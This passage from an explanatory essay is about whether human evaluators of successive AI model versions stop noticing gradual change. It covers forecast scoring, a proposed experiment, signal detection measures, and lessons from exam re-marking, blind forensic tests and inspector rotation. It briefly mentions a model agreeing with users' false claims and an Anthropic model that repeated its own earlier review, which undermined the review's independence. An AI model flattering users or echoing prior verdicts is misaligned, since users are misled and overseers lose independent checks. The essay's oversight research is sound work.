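One result proves very little. If Nadia is well calibrated and gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent claims, six or fewer will come true about 12% of the time. With 50 such claims, 30 or fewer would come true about 0.1% of the time. But 50 claims about a single version are not independent, because one surprisingly good model could prove most of them wrong at once. She needs to spread her predictions over many versions.

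She should also forecast further ahead than the next version. If she expects task length to grow by 15% with each version and it actually grows by 20%, her forecast for the next version will be only about 4% too low, which she could easily dismiss as chance, but her forecast for ten versions ahead will be about 35% too low. If staff already use unfinished snapshots of the next version every day, longer forecasts are also the only ones they can make about a model they haven't seen.

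The same method works for character. Nadia might give a 30% chance that version 11 will agree with a user's false claim in more than 42 of 100 test conversations. If it agrees in 44, her forecast scores 0.98. A few such misses could mean that she has been mistaking a steady rise for random variation.

When an evaluator's estimates keep missing in the same direction, she needs to change the growth rate she assumes, not just her next estimate. If she is as likely to guess too high as too low, eight results in a row would exceed her estimates by chance only once in 256 times. After a run like that, she should base her starting estimate on the recorded trend and write down her reason whenever she departs from it.

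## Testing whether evaluators have stopped noticing

Nadia's manager can learn from scored predictions that her sense of pace is wrong, but not whether seeing a long run of weekly versions caused the error. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who followed a series of versions with equally skilled people who did not. The experiment would need only saved versions, willing participants and about three months.

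### An experiment with ten versions

The researchers would first need to know how much the model had actually changed. They could use ten versions of a real model or, as Kaplan did, create a series by training copies of one model on increasing shares of bad examples. A separate panel would then compare version 1 with version 10 directly. Suppose the panel prefers version 10's answers 81% of the time.

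The researchers randomly assign evaluators to two groups. One group evaluates a new version of the model every week for ten weeks. The other evaluates version 1 in the first week and version 10 in the last. Both groups should work the same number of hours, but if the second group spent all of its hours on two versions, it would spend five times as long on each, which alone might explain a better result. It could instead grade answers written by people during the eight weeks in between.

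At the end, everyone does three tasks. First, they estimate from memory how often an outside judge would prefer version 10 to version 1. This has to come first because people see the old answers again in the other two tasks. Next, they rate single, unlabelled answers from both versions as acceptable or not. Finally, they read sets of answers in pairs and say whether the same version wrote both sets. In half of the pairs, both sets come from the same version. The other half should include versions close together as well as far apart, because if everyone gets nearly every pair right, the task can't show a difference between the groups.

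Each of the three ways to misjudge a series should produce a different result in a comparison between people who saw all ten versions and people who saw two.

| What went wrong | Estimate from memory | Pairs side by side | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure dulled their perception | Too small | More mistakes in telling versions apart | Verdicts on old and new answers differ less |
| They misremember version 1 | Wrong in either direction | As good as the other group | Same as the other group |
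| Their standard moved | About right | As good as the other group | They accept more, or fewer, answers from both versions |

The result in the second row could also occur if each weekly step was too small to see. People would then give a low estimate from memory and still do well with the pairs. As with Nadia, weekly notes would show which explanation was right.

Asking evaluators every week what has changed prompts them to look for change. Frey and colleagues had this problem with their slowly changing cartoons, so they added quick changes, which viewers noticed more often. Viewers could report these after each film without learning that they had missed anything. The quick changes don't seem to have distracted viewers from the slow ones, since only 4 of 58 people noticed a slow change in films without quick ones. A test with a series of models could use a similar decoy, such as a version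 that puts headings in every answer, followed two weeks later by one that doesn't.

The experiment is weakest at testing for the third failure. The Chatbot Arena votes suggest that people base their standards on long experience with every assistant they use, so ten weeks of reading may hardly change those standards. Even if both groups accepted the same share of answers, a year of daily use could still have changed what people in both groups accept.

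### Separating sensitivity from the standard

The pairs give two figures for each evaluator. Her hit rate is the share of different-version pairs that she calls different, and her false-alarm rate is the share of same-version pairs that she wrongly calls different. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, combines them in two ways:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

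c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first result, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures sensitivity and is zero for someone who guesses. The second, c, measures how much evidence the evaluator requires before reporting a difference.

| Evaluator | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
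|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 75% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 8% | 71% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| C | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

For A, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. For B, z(50%) is 0 and z(8%) is −1.405, so d′ is about 1.40. B is about as sensitive as A but more cautious, so telling her to report weaker suspicions would help. C is less sensitive, so the same advice would mostly produce more false alarms.

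These figures are imprecise for one person. If A judged 50 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for her d′ would run from about 0.8 to 1.9, which just includes C's result. The formulas also assume that people's impressions vary equally for both kinds of pair. If they don't, a change of standard can look like a change in d′. Researchers can check this assumption by asking people how confident they are in each answer.

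### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of individual estimates and δ is the difference between the groups. Suppose estimates of the win rate have a spread of 20 points, and the researchers want to detect a 10-point difference, such as average guesses of 65% in one group and 75% in the other. They need about 63 people per group, or 126 in all, which is more than many evaluation teams have. With ten per group, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points.

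A practice series would let the researchers correct for individual habits. If people's errors on it correlated at 0.6 with their errors in the main experiment, about 40 people per group would be enough. Alternatively, each person could follow one series in full and see only the first and last versions of another. If people's errors on the two series correlated at 0.5, this design would need about 32 people in total. But after the first memory test, everyone would expect a second and might memorise version 1 of the second series.

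Several companies could pool their staff to supply the 126 evaluators, for example 21 from each of six companies. Random assignment within each company would keep differences between companies from distorting the result. But the companies would have to agree on one series, and staff at the company that made it might recognise it. A problem at a single company also might not show up in the average.

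Paid raters are much easier to find. Testing them could show whether the effect exists and how large it is, so the companies would know how many staff to recruit. But paid raters have less expertise and less at stake, and novices may react differently. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, novices' standards shifted more than professionals' when people received feedback.

### What happens when examiners mark old answers again

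Exam boards have a similar problem whenever they use the same question twice. If this year's answers get lower marks, either the students were weaker or the markers were stricter. Many boards therefore use trend scoring, in which this year's markers re-mark some of last year's answers.

The drift is often small. In *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*, Li and Brown (2013) found no difference beyond random variation when markers of an English test rescored random samples of old answers. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide.

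Averages can hide changes in individual evaluators. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 markers of American school tests, whose ordinary work included answers that experts had already scored, though the markers could not tell which. As a group they did not become more or less accurate over time, but individuals varied significantly from day to day. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers 2002 to 2014, likewise describes individual markers as unstable, so a marker's severity in one year was a poor guide to their severity in the next.

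Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, measured drift within a single session. Examiners at a British medical school watched students perform clinical tasks and also scored filmed performances. Some examiners saw the films early in the session and others saw them late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the same films scored 19.9 on average when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The difference is about a third of the usual spread between scores, but nearly a quarter of all performances were close enough to the pass mark for a shift that size to change the result.

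The examiners' scores as a whole, most of them for live students, showed no reliable trend. The drift appeared only when different people judged the same performance at different times. This result is tentative because the examiners knew which performances were films. In earlier studies that Yeates and colleagues review, scores rose by 8.8% over one exam and fell by about 3% over another. A company therefore has to measure whether its evaluators have become stricter or more lenient before it can correct for the change.

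The choice of which old answers to re-mark can make markers seem to have drifted when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example with two possible marks, 1 and 2. Each answer has an even chance of getting either mark the second time, whatever it got the first time. If half of the chosen answers originally got each mark, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 of 100 originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the markers seem to have become stricter. If 80 of 100 originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and they seem to have become more lenient.

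An AI company would make this mistake if it asked Nadia to look again only at answers she had once rejected. Some of those rejections were close calls, and she would accept a few the second time even if her standard had not changed. The simplest remedy is to pick old answers at random. Donoghue and Sgammato favour another, which also works for deliberately chosen samples. A second person marks some answers at the time of the original marking, which shows how much verdicts differ when no time has passed. The company later compares the differences found in re-marking with this baseline. In their simulations, this method rarely gave false alarms, however they chose the answers.

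### Old answers without labels

A team can start re-marking now by mixing saved answers from old versions into its evaluators' weekly reading. To detect a rise in rejections from 20% to 27%, it would need about 570 answers on each occasion if it used different answers each time. If it re-marks the same ones, about 210 are enough, assuming 10% change from accepted to rejected and 3% change the other way. Twelve evaluators who each read thirty conversations a week would get through that many in about twelve weeks if one conversation in twenty was an old one. That would measure the change in the team's average, but measuring the change in a single evaluator would take almost three years.

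The Houston Forensic Science Center has run hidden tests of this kind since 2015, with a target of 5% of completed cases. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts completed 901 tests by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 of them as tests. Some were recognised because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. One examiner, who had never handled the gun in her case, thought it "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that it was a test.

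AI evaluators may be better at spotting old material, because old answers contain outdated facts and old verbal habits, such as OpenAI's goblins. Whoever prepares the test should choose questions that don't reveal the date and ask evaluators afterwards which answers they thought were old. Houston gave staff a coffee-shop gift card for each test they caught, which produced useful reports but also made staff more alert to the programme. Evaluators who are looking for tests may not read as they normally do.

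The main cost is labour. Saved answers cost almost nothing, whereas Houston spent about $16,000 on its first 400 tubes of blood. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, but a team that re-marks eighteen conversations a week could presumably manage with much less staff time.

Easy tests can be falsely reassuring. Houston's analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so the overall result could not show whether anyone was slowly getting worse. To measure a shift in evaluators' standards, a team should include plenty of borderline answers, because their ratings change first.

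Announced tests can also give false reassurance, because people may be more accurate when they know they are being checked. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to record how mothers and children behaved on film. The students' agreement with the correct record fell by an average of 16% once open checking stopped. Telling some of them that about a fifth of their work would be randomly checked did not prevent the fall. Others knew which days would have checks, and they did better on those days than just before or after. Accuracy also fell in an earlier experiment, reported in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, when observers thought nobody could check them.

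The students' accuracy dropped at once and then stayed roughly level. Habituation should build up gradually, so this pattern looks more like reduced effort or training that ended too soon. A team that sees its evaluators' accuracy fall should check when it fell before blaming long exposure to the models.

### Pairs with no difference

To calculate d′, a team needs a false-alarm rate, so it also needs pairs in which both samples come from the same version. Kaplan used the same null test on models. People see many differences that don't exist. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers stated a preference between two identical products. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizeable share of people do so even when they can answer "no preference".

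Evaluators spend time reading these pairs without learning anything about the new model. A team needs about 60 of them to measure a false-alarm rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points. It can spread the pairs over several evaluators and weeks, but it then gets an average rate instead of one for each person.

An evaluator should judge whether the same version wrote both samples, not whether the samples differ, because even two samples from one version differ. If she learns that the same version wrote both samples in half the pairs, she may demand more evidence before reporting a change than she does in ordinary work, where she expects every new version to differ from the last. This should affect her d′ less than her hit rate, but neither c nor her false-alarm rate would describe how she normally judges.

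### Newcomers and rotation

A factory inspector on a first visit is like Heuer's analyst who is new to a country, and researchers can check the inspector's findings against what happened later. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined seven years of US government inspections of medical device factories. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that an inspector's findings on a first visit were highly predictive of later product recalls, but findings on repeat visits were "not nearly as predictive".

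The weaker prediction of recalls suggests that returning inspectors had become worse at telling good factories from bad ones, not just more lenient. If they had only become equally lenient with every factory, the factories they criticised most should still have had the most recalls. The proposed experiment would look for the same loss of sensitivity.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports researchers' estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The researchers used records of 4,767 inspections and did not assign inspectors at random, so returning inspectors may have visited different kinds of factory. Inspectors also get to know the people at a factory and may befriend them or trust them too much. An evaluator who reads unlabelled transcripts has less reason to do either.

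Newcomers can miss problems too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, but audit teams also reported fewer when they were less experienced or less trained. A company that replaces its best evaluator with a beginner may therefore notice fewer problems. The lower count on repeat visits is also ambiguous, because some factories may have fixed the problems the auditor found the first time.

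For AI, the best newcomer is an experienced evaluator who hasn't seen the recent versions. Such people are hard to find when staff use unfinished models every day, and each can serve only once because she will then have seen the current version. Nadia's manager could choose two of her twelve evaluators at random each quarter and keep them from seeing the series until its last version. This would reduce the team's reading of new versions by a sixth, though the two could do other work in the meantime.

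When the two return, they should do the same three tasks as everyone else. If they report more problems than their colleagues, the colleagues may have stopped noticing, but the returning pair may instead have raised false alarms or reported faults that the others noted months earlier and no longer mention. The pair's false-alarm rates and the old notes would help the manager tell which. Two people are far too few for a reliable comparison in any one quarter, but the results would accumulate, and random selection would make them a small, slow version of the missing experiment.

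### Reviews from the ground up

In a periodic review, reviewers judge the current version as if nobody had judged the earlier ones. They read a large new sample, compare it with a frozen reference and decide again which faults matter. This is the only one of the four checks that can easily reveal a fault nobody thought to include in the tests. It also takes the most staff time, because experienced people have to leave other work, perhaps for weeks. A company in a hurry to release a model will want to postpone the review, which is harder to do if the date was fixed in advance.

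A review is independent only if the reviewers reach their own conclusions before reading earlier reviews. When Anthropic's model found its own earlier review, it largely repeated it, so the new review was not independent. Human reviewers should record their verdicts before they open the previous report, and at least one of them should have had no part in writing that report.

Reviewers who start afresh may choose new questions and apply new definitions, so their review can disagree with the earlier one even if the model has not changed. When this happens, the team should give the new questions to the old version and show its answers to the new reviewers without saying which version wrote them. If the reviewers find the same fault in those answers, the old version already had it, and the earlier review missed it or accepted it. If they don't, the model has probably changed.
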